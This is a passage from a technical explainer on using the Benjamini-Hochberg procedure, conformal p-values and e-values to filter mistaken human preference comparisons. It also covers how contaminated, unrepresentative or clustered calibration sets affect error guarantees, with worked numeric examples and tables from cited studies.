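| 8 | 0.43 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.10 | No |

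BH rejects the first six items. A flat cut-off of 0.05 would reject five, and the Bonferroni correction, which here requires a p-value of at most 0.01, would reject two.

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure can reject an item whose p-value is above the limit for its rank. If the third and fourth p-values were 0.035 and 0.036, the third would be above its limit of 0.03, but BH would still reject it because the fourth would be below its limit of 0.04.

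The limits in the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure come from a rough estimate of the share of rejections that are wrong. If all ten items were genuine, on average 0.6 of them would have p-values at or below 0.06. Six items do, so if those six are rejected, about 0.6 of them, or 10%, should be wrong rejections. BH uses the largest cut-off at which this estimate stays within the chosen level.

The next table shows how the cut-off changes in batches of 100,000 comparisons, again at a level of 10%. It assumes a very large calibration set and that the scores of genuine and mistaken items follow normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. With these distributions, a flat cut-off of 0.05 catches 64% of the mistakes.

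| Mistaken comparisons | BH cut-off | Mistaken ones rejected | Genuine ones rejected | Rejections that are wrong | The same with a flat 0.05 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0006 | 530 | 56 | 9.5% | 60% |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 6,500 | 565 | 8% | 24% |
| 40,000 | 0.021 | 19,300 | 1,230 | 6% | 11% |

BH keeps the share of wrong rejections low in the cleanest batch by rejecting so little that it finds only 11% of the 5,000 mistakes there, compared with 48% in the batch with 40,000 mistakes. It also needs every p-value in the batch before it can reject anything, so feedback that arrives continuously requires other procedures.

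### Why the limit holds when items share a calibration set

The last table also shows that the actual error is lower than the level, and that the gap grows with the number of mistakes. A short calculation explains this. Suppose BH rejects *r* items at level α, so that its cut-off is α*r*/*m*. A genuine item has a p-value that low with probability at most α*r*/*m*, and if BH rejects it, it makes up 1/*r* of the rejections. Its expected contribution to the false discovery proportion is therefore at most

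$$\frac{\alpha r}{m} \times \frac{1}{r} = \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

This is the same for every *r*. Adding up the contributions of all $m_0$ genuine items gives

$$\text{FDR} \leq \frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha$$

The false discovery rate (FDR) is at most the level times the share of comparisons that are genuine. If 20% of the comparisons are mistaken, a level of 10% keeps the FDR at or below 8%. A developer who knew this share could raise the level to 12.5% and still keep the FDR at or below 10%.

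The share of genuine items can also be estimated from the batch. Genuine items have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while mistaken items rarely have high ones, so the number of high p-values indicates how many items are genuine. John Storey's correction divides the level by the estimated share, which helps most when mistakes are common. In the batch of ten, two p-values exceed 0.5. The correction adds one to this count for safety and divides by five, the number expected to exceed 0.5 if all ten items were genuine, which gives an estimate of 60%. The level rises to 16.7%, but BH still rejects the same six items.

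The calculation treated *r* as a fixed number, but *r* depends on all the p-values. A fuller proof gives the same bound when the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values are not independent, because the filter ranks every item against the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few low-scoring genuine items, every p-value in the batch tends to be too low.

Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two genuine items have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the size of the calibration set. With 999 calibration items this is about 0.001, but small correlations add up over a large batch. Their example is Fisher's combination test, which pools a batch's p-values to judge whether it contains any outliers. The test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate is 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, and it approaches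 50% as the batch grows.

BH avoids this problem because the p-values are positively dependent. For the proof, this means that learning that one genuine item has a higher p-value never makes it less likely that the others are high too. BH would do worst if a genuine item tended to get a low p-value when few other items did, because one false rejection would then be a large share of the total. With positive dependence, a low p-value for one genuine item tends to come with low p-values elsewhere, so the false rejection is one of many. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this property, so the bound above applies. They also prove that Storey's correction keeps the FDR within the level, which positive dependence alone would not guarantee.

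The proofs assume that genuine items are independent of one another and of the calibration set. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so a developer who draws an unlucky set may exceed the chosen error level in batch after batch.

### A test on mislabelled images

Yu and colleagues developed BHN, a method that applies BH directly to finding wrong labels. For each image, the null hypothesis is that the image and its label come from the distribution of correctly labelled data. The alternative is that they come from a distribution of corrupted examples. BHN splits a set of clean data into two halves, trains a neural network on one, and uses the other as the calibration set. An image's score is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to its recorded label. BHN turns the scores into conformal p-values and runs BH on them. The paper's main theorem gives the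 same bound, the level times the share of correct labels.

The researchers tested BHN on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories instead of 10, after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. They set the target limit on the share of wrong rejections at 10% in every test.

| Data and share of labels corrupted | Bound on BHN's FDR | BHN's wrong flags | Corrupt labels BHN found | Confident learning's wrong flags | Corrupt labels confident learning found |
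|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 4% | 3.8% | 95.9% | 40.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 7% | 7.2% | 91.1% | 70.2% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 6% | 6.0% | 91.2% | 60.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 4% | 4.1% | 81.3% | 39.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 7% | 7.8% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 6% | 6.5% | 73.0% | 60.6% | 91.7% |

BHN's error stayed below 10% in all six tests and was close to the bound each time. Four results were slightly above the bound, which can happen because the bound applies to the average error over calibration sets.

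The comparison with confident learning is less informative than it looks, because confident learning seems to have failed in this particular set-up. Its flags were about as accurate as random ones in all six tests, and judging by the figures, it flagged between 84 and 94% of all the labels. On Larson and Leach's scanned documents, it did several times better than chance. SimiFeat-V, which checks an image's label against those of similar images, is a better comparison. Between 12 and 49% of its flags were wrong, and it found 54 to 91% of the corrupt labels. However, neither alternative used the clean data. In the runs that varied the amount of noise, the noisy images made up 60% of the training set. That left up to 40% for BHN's clean set, and few developers could verify that much of their feedback.

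The noise was also synthetic. The wrong label was a random category in one version, the next category on the list in another, and dependent on the picture in the third. In all three, the picture had no effect on whether an image received a wrong label. The images that kept their correct labels were therefore a random sample of all the images, like the calibration set, so the theorem's main assumption held by design. People, however, make more mistakes on some items than on others.

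Yu and colleagues used one data set with real errors, Clothing1M, which holds a million pictures from shopping websites. They trained the network on 47,570 clean images and calibrated with 14,313 more. A classifier trained on the images BHN kept was 75.5% accurate, compared with 70.3% without any cleaning and 73.2% with the best alternative. They report no FDR for this data set, so the test doesn't show whether the FDR stayed within the limit.

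Comparisons of two responses are probably harder to filter than photographs. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, BHN worked well even when its network identified only about 49% of images correctly. A network that confuses wolves with foxes can still give "bicycle" a very low probability. In a comparison, the only possible wrong label is the other response, which may be nearly as good. A model that picked the right response 49% of the time would be useless as a filter because it would do no better than guessing.

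### Tests on preference data

No published study appears to have tested BH or conformal p-values on individual comparisons of AI responses. The closest work limits the FDR among flagged annotators instead. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) looks for people whose choices depend on whether an option appears on the left or the right. In its model, a choice depends on the difference in quality between the two options, the annotator's position bias, and random noise. The null hypothesis is that the position bias is zero.

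One method uses knockoffs instead of p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of an annotator's column in the model, with the same correlations with everything else but no real effect. If the copies often look as biased as the annotators, many of the apparent biases must be noise, so the method flags fewer annotators.

In simulations with 150 annotators, 50 of them biased, the method found at least 48 of the 50 on average. The target false discovery rate (FDR) was 10%, but the measured FDR ranged from 9.7% to 12.6% and was above 10% in 14 of the 16 settings. The paper proves the strict limit only for a more cautious version of the cut-off.

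On real data the true FDR is unknown. In one data set, 340 people made 8,823 choices about which of two universities was more attractive. The method flagged 36 people, and 18 of them had clicked only one side. One of those 18 had made a single choice, which is too little evidence of a habit. The method does have an advantage over counting clicks, because it also considers whether a person's choices agree with the overall ranking. In a data set about reading difficulty, two annotators had each clicked left six times out of six. The method flagged only the one whose choices agreed with the ranking three times, and not the other, whose choices agreed five times. A pipeline that shows AI responses in random order could run the same test, but it would detect only carelessness that takes the form of favoring one side.

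Some methods for cleaning AI preference data have a different kind of theoretical guarantee. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat corrupted choices as rare outliers and estimate them together with the reward model. They prove that the method identifies the outliers consistently if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the data set. This condition requires the share of corrupted choices to shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so it fails if annotators keep making mistakes on 20% of comparisons.

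*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) controls the opposite error, the share of accepted labels that are wrong. Its method, Conformal Labeling, selects which machine-made labels to accept. In its experiments, which included open-ended text generation, the error consistently stayed below the target. The same idea could limit the mistakes left in accepted human feedback, which BH does not do. However, the developer would need verified examples of mistakes for calibration.

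### How a small calibration set stops BH from rejecting anything

A calibration set of 999 items cannot produce a p-value below 0.001. In a batch of 100,000 with a level of 10%, BH's limit for rank *k* is *k* divided by one million, so the limit first reaches 0.001 at rank 1,000. BH must therefore reject at least 1,000 items or none. One way to reach this minimum is for 1,000 items to score below every calibration item. Another is for 2,000 items to have at most one calibration score at or below their own, since the limit at rank 2,000 is 0.002. In general, the smallest possible number of rejections is

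$$\frac{m}{(n+1)\,\alpha}$$

rounded up to a whole number.

This limit matters most in clean data. In the earlier batch with 5,000 mistakes, BH would reject about 590 items if the calibration set were very large. With 999 calibration items, it rejects nothing for about four calibration sets out of five. For the rest, the lowest calibration score happens to be high enough that at least 1,000 items fall below it, and BH rejects them all. About 15% or more of those rejections are wrong. The FDR is still only about 4%, because it averages over all calibration sets and counts those with no rejections as zero.

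One remedy is to verify more feedback. With 9,999 calibration items, BH could reject as few as 100 items in this batch. A developer could instead split the batch into 100 smaller ones of 1,000, in each of which BH could reject as few as ten items. This helps if the mistakes are concentrated in a few of the smaller batches, but the 10% limit would then apply to each one separately. If none of the feedback were mistaken, as many as ten of the 100 batches on average might still contain rejections, all of them wrong.

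Another approach is to smooth the p-values with random numbers. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study a version that works as follows:

$$\text{smoothed } p = \frac{A + (E+1)\,U}{n+1}$$

*A* is the number of calibration items that look more suspicious than the new item, *E* is the number with exactly the same score, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each item. An item that scores below all 999 calibration items now gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.001 instead of exactly 0.001. The formula also stops tied scores from pushing p-values up. Deng and Fu prove that the smoothed p-values remain positively dependent and that BH's bound still holds.

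The gain from smoothing can be small. Suppose 800 items in the batch of 100,000 score below every item in the calibration set. Ordinary BH rejects none of them. With smoothing, BH has an 80% chance of rejecting at least one, but on average it rejects only about 20, chosen at random.

Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest random numbers to the items with the most suspicious scores can invalidate the p-values. The smallest of many random draws is usually much lower than a typical draw, so a genuine item that happens to have the most suspicious score in its group gets a p-value that is too low. Assigning the numbers this way doesn't change how many items BH rejects, but it changes which ones, and in some of their simulations the FDR rose above the level. They conclude that smoothing is not generally a substitute for a larger calibration set, because it removes the gaps between p-values without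 adding any information about how genuine items score.

### Rejecting by calibrated probabilities

If a filter can estimate each item's probability of being genuine, the developer can limit the FDR without p-values. The filter sorts the items from the least to the most likely to be genuine and rejects them in order for as long as the average probability of the rejected items stays within the level. For example, with a level of 10%:

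| Probability of being genuine | Average so far | Reject? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.120 | No |

The rule rejects four items. If their estimated probabilities of being genuine are right, the sum of those probabilities is the expected number of genuine items rejected, here 0.3. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, use the same kind of sum to estimate how many of a set of selected items meet a requirement. The fourth item has a 15% chance of being genuine, which is above the level, but the items before it have lower chances and bring the average down.

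This rule has no minimum number of rejections, so it can reject a single item out of 100,000 if that item is almost certainly mistaken. It also needs no exchangeable calibration set at the time of filtering, but its limit on the share of wrong rejections depends on the probabilities being right.

If the filter's probabilities are all half as large as they should be, the four rejected items have a true average of 15%, although the filter's estimate is 7.5%. Probabilities that are right on average can fail too, because the rule rejects the items with the lowest probabilities first, and so tends to select those whose probabilities are too low. Suppose 10,000 items each have a 20% chance of being genuine, but the filter gives half of them 5% and the other half 35%, which average to the correct 20%. The rule rejects all 5,000 items in the first half and 1,000 from the second, and the filter's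 probabilities imply that 10% of these rejections are wrong. The true figure is 20%, so the developer loses 1,200 genuine items instead of the expected 600.

A change in the share of mistakes also makes the probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a developer calibrates them on data in which 20% of comparisons are mistaken, and a comparison with a certain score has a 5% chance of being genuine. If only 5% of the next batch is mistaken, and genuine and mistaken comparisons score as before, a comparison with that score has a 20% chance of being genuine. BH does not have this problem, because its p-values depend only on how genuine comparisons score.

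This rule needs the probability that a piece of feedback is mistaken. A reward model's output can't be used for this, because the model estimates what share of annotators would make a choice, not whether they would stand by it. The developer has to estimate the probability from feedback that reviewers have verified as genuine or mistaken. The rule therefore suits a pipeline with plenty of verified feedback of both kinds and a fairly stable rate of mistakes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) is safer when that rate changes from batch to batch.

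### Bounding the error in the batch at hand

BH limits the average share of rejections that are wrong, but a developer may want to know how many could be wrong in one batch. The confident threshold for the false rejection rate, which is the 39th lowest of 999 calibration scores for a 5% limit, gives an upper bound. In a batch of 100,000, a filter with this threshold should reject no more than about 5,000 genuine items. If it rejects 14,900 items in total, at most about 34% of them are wrong. In the batch with 20,000 mistakes, the actual figure would be about 21%. The bound is loose partly because it allows for all 100,000 items being genuine.

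This works for only one threshold, which the developer must choose in advance. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song and colleagues provide bounds that hold for every threshold at once. They use the fact that the joint distribution of genuine items' conformal p-values depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch, so a computer can simulate it without any real data:

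1. Draw random numbers to stand for the calibration scores and the batch's scores, and compute the p-values.
2. Record what share of the p-values falls at or below each possible threshold.
3. Repeat this many times, and find a curve that stays above the recorded shares at every threshold in 90% of the simulations.
4. At any threshold, multiply the height of the curve by the number of items in the batch to bound the number of false rejections, then divide by the number of items that the filter actually rejects.

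Two refinements tighten the result. One uses the number of high p-values to put an upper limit on how many items are genuine. The other uses the limit on false rejections at a stricter threshold to set a limit at a looser one. If the stricter threshold has at most 10 false rejections and the looser one rejects 50 more items, the looser one has at most 60.

At a 90% confidence level, the bounds held at every threshold in 96 of 100 simulated runs, each with 1,000 calibration items and 1,000 test items. They also held in 92 of 100 runs on data about how strongly drugs bind to their targets.

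Song and colleagues also tested what happens when an analyst adjusts BH's level after looking at the results. The analyst started at 5% and raised the level in steps of 5 percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the items. The final level understated the actual false discovery proportion, while the simultaneous bound stayed above it. A developer who keeps loosening a filter until it removes enough feedback makes the same mistake. The simultaneous bound allows the threshold to be chosen after seeing the results, but it is conservative at any single threshold, including the one that BH would choose.

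### E-values and choosing the level afterwards

E-values offer another way to choose the level after seeing the data. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the item being genuine, as a small p-value is. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain e-values as bets in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. A gambler stakes $1 against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavorable to the gambler if it is true, and the e-value is the money left afterwards. Ending up with $50 is unlikely if the null hypothesis is true.

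The e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from highest to lowest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$k \times e_{(k)} \geq \frac{m}{\alpha}$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the *k*th highest. It then rejects the top *k* items. Unlike BH, it limits the FDR under any kind of dependence, so it would still work if the p-values lacked the positive dependence that BH's proof requires.

The e-BH procedure usually rejects fewer items than BH. Madras and colleagues turn a p-value into an e-value with the formula $\kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes beforehand. With κ at 0.5, the ten p-values from the start of this section become e-values of 15.8, 7.9, 4.6 and so on. To reject any items at a level of 10%, e-BH needs *k* times the *k*th e-value to reach 100 for some *k*, but the highest it gets is 15.8. BH rejects six of these items, while e-BH rejects none, whatever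 the value of κ. Madras and colleagues used e-BH in a search for patterns in the behaviour of AI models, where it brought the FDR of several language-model methods down to around the 10% target but cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Those methods had no error limit before, so the 36% doesn't show how much BH would have lost on the same task.

The compensation is freedom over the level. Suppose a developer looks at the e-values and decides to reject the top *k* items. The lowest level at which e-BH would do this is

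$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{m}{k \times e_{(k)}}$$

Every rejected item has an e-value of at least $m/(k\hat{\alpha})$. Each genuine item among them therefore adds $1/(k\hat{\alpha})$ to the ratio of the false discovery proportion to $\hat{\alpha}$, and this is at most its e-value divided by *m*. Genuine items have an average e-value of at most 1, so the expected ratio can't exceed 1, however the developer chose *k*:

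$$E\left[\frac{\text{false discovery proportion}}{\hat{\alpha}}\right] \leq 1$$

Zhu and Simeone build a method on this guarantee. It produces a series of possible selections, each with an estimated error, and the user picks the one with the best balance between size and reliability. For example, a developer could use it to remove at least 5,000 comparisons and report the error estimate for that selection.

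The guarantee limits only the average ratio of the actual share of wrong rejections to the estimated share, so the average estimate can still be below the true FDR. Suppose that in half of all batches the estimate is 10% and no rejections are wrong, while in the other half the estimate is 50% and every rejection is wrong. The ratios are 0 and 2, which average 1, as the guarantee allows, but the average estimate is 30% and the true FDR is 50%. Zhu and Simeone note that the average estimate is only approximately an upper bound on the FDR, and the approximation is good when the estimates vary little from batch to batch. A developer who needs a statement about one particular batch should use the simultaneous bounds instead.

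E-values also require a large calibration set. One way to compute a conformal e-value is to divide an item's suspicion score by the average of that score and the *n* calibration scores, which gives a value of at most *n* + 1. With 999 calibration items, 100,000 comparisons and a level of 10%, e-BH therefore also rejects either at least 1,000 of them or none.

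## When the calibration set is contaminated or unrepresentative

The conformal limits in the last two sections assume that the calibration set contains only genuine feedback and that it resembles the genuine feedback the filter will later process. In practice, reviewers miss some mistakes, and verified comparisons often come from older models, easier prompts or a handful of annotators. Some of these faults only make the filter reject fewer mistakes than it could, while others raise its error rate above the limit.

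### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Suppose a calibration set of 999 comparisons includes 50 mistaken ones, and the limit on the false rejection rate is 5%. Suppose also that the scores of genuine and mistaken comparisons follow normal distributions two standard deviations apart, as in earlier examples. About half of the 50 lowest scores then belong to mistaken comparisons, so the threshold is too low. The false rejection rate falls to 2.5%, and the catch rate falls from 64% to 52%.

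Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this result. With $n_0$ genuine and $n_1$ mistaken items in the calibration set, and a limit of α,

$$\text{false rejection rate} \leq \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(h - \alpha)$$

where *h* is the average share of the calibration set's own mistakes that score beyond the threshold. The filter is therefore too cautious whenever it catches these mistakes more often than α, which almost any useful filter does.

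The exception is a mistake that looks normal to the filter. If annotators, reviewers and the reward model all accept the same confidently stated falsehood, the mistaken choice gets a high score. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a particle physics paper, warns that the limit can also fail if the contamination is adversarial or enters the data used to train the score. But extra mistakes can raise the false rejection rate only by a limited amount. If none of the 50 had a low score, the threshold would be the 50th lowest of 949 genuine scores, and the filter would reject 50/950, or 5.3%, of genuine feedback.

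Removing genuine items from the calibration set is more dangerous. A developer who suspects contamination might delete the lowest-scoring items without checking them, but some of those are genuine, and without them the threshold is too high. Bashari and colleagues compared this shortcut with a method they call Label-Trim:

1. Score the calibration set and pick out the most suspicious items, 50 in their main tests.
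2. Have people check these items.
3. Remove the ones that are really outliers and keep the rest.
4. Recompute the p-values with the remaining calibration set.

They tested both on photographs from CIFAR-10, with images from six other collections as outliers and a 1% limit on false rejections. These are the averages:

| Outliers in the calibration set | False rejections with no cleaning | With unchecked deletion | With Label-Trim | Outliers caught with Label-Trim, relative to no cleaning |
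|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times |

A perfectly clean calibration set would have caught 1.96 times as many outliers in the last row, so 50 checks recovered most of the loss. Using the 50 checks to build a small clean calibration set instead caught no outliers, because a p-value computed from 50 items can't be below 1/51.

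The proof for Label-Trim requires the number of checks to be at most α(*n* + 1), which is 50 for a calibration set of 999 and a 5% limit. In the example with 50 mistakes, checking the 50 lowest scores would remove about 26 of the mistakes. The false rejection rate would rise to about 4.5%, still within the limit, and the catch rate would recover to 62%. The reviewers shouldn't see the filter's scores, because if they defer to the filter, the recheck becomes the unchecked deletion in the table.

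A developer may also want to know whether a recheck is worthwhile. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes tests for whether a data source contains contaminated items. In one set of simulations, the best test almost always detected contamination with as few as 20 clean calibration items. A few dozen comparisons that several reviewers had verified could serve as the clean items for testing the rest of the calibration set.

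### Wrong labels and biased reviewers

Mistakes can also replace genuine items in the calibration set instead of adding to them. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) built lists of possible labels for an image that should include the right label 90% of the time. They calibrated the lists on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The lists then included the majority's label about 93% of the time, so the errors made the method more cautious.

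In a simulation with ten categories, random errors had the same effect. But when the errors relabelled the rarest category as the most common one, the lists included the right label less than 90% of the time. Annotators who always pick the longer response could cause a similar problem. They make mistakes on pairs where the shorter response is better, so the calibration set loses genuine choices of a shorter response. If the reward model also favours length, these are the genuine choices with the lowest scores, and losing them raises the threshold.

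The direction of reviewers' errors also matters when a pipeline selects feedback to accept. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, simulated selecting items whose true value exceeds a set standard, using 1,000 calibration items with noisy values. With noise that averaged zero, the false discovery rate (FDR) stayed within its limit, but power fell by more than 20%. When the noise pushed the recorded values upwards, the FDR rose well above the limit. Reviewers who grade calibration feedback too generously would raise the FDR in the same way.

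If reviewers' errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, the correction is simple. Suppose reviewers give the wrong verdict 5% of the time, whatever the item, and the developer wants at most 10% of the accepted feedback to be mistaken. If 10% of it is mistaken, the reviewers would be expected to label 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% as mistaken. The developer can therefore accept feedback until the reviewers' figure reaches 14%. Stopping when it reaches 10% would discard good items unnecessarily. For less regular errors, Yu, Wei and Jing reweight the calibration items using an estimate of the noise, but their guarantee holds only as the data sets grow without limit.

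### Easier prompts, older models and other annotators

An uncontaminated calibration set can still be unrepresentative of the incoming prompts. Suppose 20% of its prompts are hard, and the threshold rejects 2% of genuine choices on easy prompts and 17% on hard ones, or 5% overall. If half of the incoming prompts are hard, the threshold rejects 9.5% of genuine choices. If the incoming prompts are easier than the calibration prompts, it rejects a smaller share of them than it did in calibration.

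A rise in rejections could mean that the calibration set is unrepresentative or that annotators are making more mistakes, and the developer can't tell which from the filter's output alone. The developer can compare the topics, response lengths and model versions in the calibration set with those in the incoming feedback, or train a classifier to tell the two sets' prompts and responses apart. If the classifier does better than chance, the sets differ. To measure the effect on false rejections, the developer has to verify a fresh sample of incoming feedback.

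Fresh verification also provides a new calibration set, which is the safest repair. A cheaper one is to weight the old set. Each calibration item gets a weight equal to how common its type is in the incoming feedback, divided by how common it is in the calibration set. In the example, easy items get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The p-value then adds up weights instead of counting items:

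$$p = \frac{w_{\text{new}} + \text{total weight of calibration items scoring at or below the new item}}{w_{\text{new}} + \text{total weight of all calibration items}}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, use a version that breaks ties at random. Weighting brings the false rejection rate in the example back to 5%, but makes the p-values coarser. A hard comparison that scores below all 999 calibration items now gets a p-value of 0.0025 instead of 0.001.

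The weights correct only for differences in features the developer has recorded. For them to work, genuine choices must be distributed the same way in both sets among comparisons with the same features. This may still hold when the mix of prompts changes, but it will fail when new annotators have different tastes, because they make different genuine choices on the same pairs. Weighting also can't help when a new model's responses resemble nothing in the calibration set, because the set has no similar comparisons to give more weight to.

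### Weighted p-values and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

If the weights are right, each weighted p-value is valid, so a flat cut-off of 0.05 still limits the false rejection rate to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure is less safe because its proof relies on positive dependence among the p-values, and Jin and Candès show that weighting can break this dependence. BH still stayed within its limit in all their experiments, but whether it always would remained an open question.

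Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, settles the question with a counterexample in which BH has an FDR of 11.4% at a level of 10%, with 80 calibration items and 8 test items. The example depends on a few calibration items with very large weights, up to 137 times the smallest. When a draw includes too few of these, the p-values of null items are too low. In the counterexample, the same draws also lead BH to reject more of the other items, which loosens its cut-off when the null p-values are already too low.

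The excess is usually modest. Let *B* be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, *n* the size of the calibration set and *m* the size of the batch. Across more than 900 configurations that Lim optimised to make BH fail, the FDR never exceeded 1.52 times the level. When *B* was at most a tenth of *n*, it also obeyed

$$\frac{\text{FDR}}{\alpha} - 1 \leq 0.17\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{n\alpha}}$$

With 999 calibration items, a batch of 100, a level of 10% and weights that differ by a factor of 4, the right-hand side is 0.34, so the FDR should be at most 13.4%. This is only a rule of thumb. The bound Lim proves is about ten times looser, and keeping that bound below 30% in the same case would take about 150,000 verified comparisons.

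These worst cases come mostly from selecting promising candidates. Outlier detection is closer to feedback filtering. For that task, Lim finds in a simplified limiting model that the stronger of the two mechanisms behind the excess disappears when the weight ratio is small enough relative to the calibration set. A developer who needs an exact guarantee can use weighted conformalized selection, which Jin and Candès designed for this purpose. It computes a separate set of auxiliary p-values to find each item's threshold, and it keeps the FDR at or below the target level when the weights are known. Errors in estimated weights can still push the FDR above that level.

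### When hard items attract more mistakes

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test on Clothing1M, a dataset of shopping photographs, which showed that the chance of a wrong label depended on the picture. In preference data, annotators are less likely to repeat a slight preference than a strong one when asked again.

The theorem behind BHN, the image-label method, assumes that genuine items in the incoming data follow the same distribution as the clean sample. This assumption fails if hard items are mislabeled more often, because they then make up a smaller share of the genuine items than of a clean sample in which every label has been corrected. Yu and colleagues used artificial errors that were no more common on hard images, so their experiments didn't test this case.

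Suppose half of all comparisons are hard, and annotators get 30% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones wrong. Suppose also that genuine choices score about one standard deviation lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, the limit on false rejections is 5%, and the calibration set is large.

| How the developer builds the calibration set | Hard items in it | Easy genuine items rejected | Hard genuine items rejected | Actual false rejection rate |
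|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct every label in a random sample, as BHN assumes | 50% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Review a random sample and keep the genuine items | 44% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| The same, but reviewers drop half of the hard genuine items as too difficult to settle | 28% | 1.8% | 13.2% | 6.8% |

In the first row, the uneven mistakes make the filter slightly conservative, so its false rejection rate stays below the limit BHN guarantees. Annotators could instead make more mistakes on simple prompts if they rushed through those and took care over difficult ones. With the two mistake rates swapped, the false rejection rate would be 5.5%.

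BHN's 10% limit holds even then, provided the items are independent. If every annotator had answered without a mistake, the incoming data would look like the clean sample, and on average at most 5% of it would fall below a 5% cut-off. Mistakes can only take items out of this genuine group, so genuine items below the cut-off still make up at most 5% of the whole batch on average. The same reasoning applies to BH. In the earlier proof, each genuine item added at most α/*m* to the FDR. Counting all *m* items, mistaken or not, gives a total of at most α. With 20% of the data mistaken, however, the tighter bound of 8% in BHN's theorem can fail.

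The third row is the main concern, because no such argument applies to it. The developer can detect the problem by checking whether reviewers failed to settle a larger share of hard items than of easy ones. More reviewing time or a second reviewer may settle some of the missing hard items. Otherwise, the developer can restore the 5% rate by giving a weight of 2 to each hard item that reviewers settled, provided the hard items they dropped resemble the ones they kept.

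Uneven mistakes also reduce the catch rate. According to the survey, methods for picking out clean examples can perform considerably worse on such noise because correct and incorrect labels become harder to tell apart.

### Many comparisons from few people

A thousand comparisons by 20 annotators carry less information than a thousand by 1,000 annotators, because one person's choices share that person's habits. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

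$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

Here *b* is the number of comparisons per annotator, and ρ is how strongly two comparisons by the same annotator are correlated in whether they score below the threshold. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative. If each annotator makes 50 comparisons and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 comparisons are as informative as about 169 independent ones.

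Clustering mainly makes the error rate less predictable. With a 5% limit, the standard deviation of the false rejection rate across calibration sets is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 independent items, but 1.7 when clustering reduces them to the equivalent of 169. In the clustered case, roughly one calibration set in six gives a rate of 6.7% or more. This increase applies when the filter will judge other people's feedback. If the same 20 annotators will produce all the feedback in the same proportions, the calibration set already reflects their habits.

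A developer can spot clustering by counting how many of the 50 lowest calibration scores belong to each annotator. With 20 equally active annotators, each should have two or three. If three annotators account for most of the 50 scores, the scores are heavily clustered.

Hierarchical conformal prediction restores the guarantee for new annotators. It needs what *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) calls hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that the annotators are exchangeable with one another and so are the comparisons by each annotator. As Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, the method gives every annotator equal weight and reserves one more share for the new person. With *K* annotators in the calibration set, the p-value becomes

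$$p = \frac{1 + \text{sum over annotators of the share of their items scoring at or below the new item}}{K + 1}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 calibration comparisons. The last column shows how many of them can score at or below a new item before a filter with a 5% limit must keep that item.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Equivalent independent comparisons if ρ = 0.1 | Lowest possible p-value | Scores allowed at or below the new item |
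|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 169 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 | 1.0% | 40 |
| 200 | 5 | 714 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 49 |

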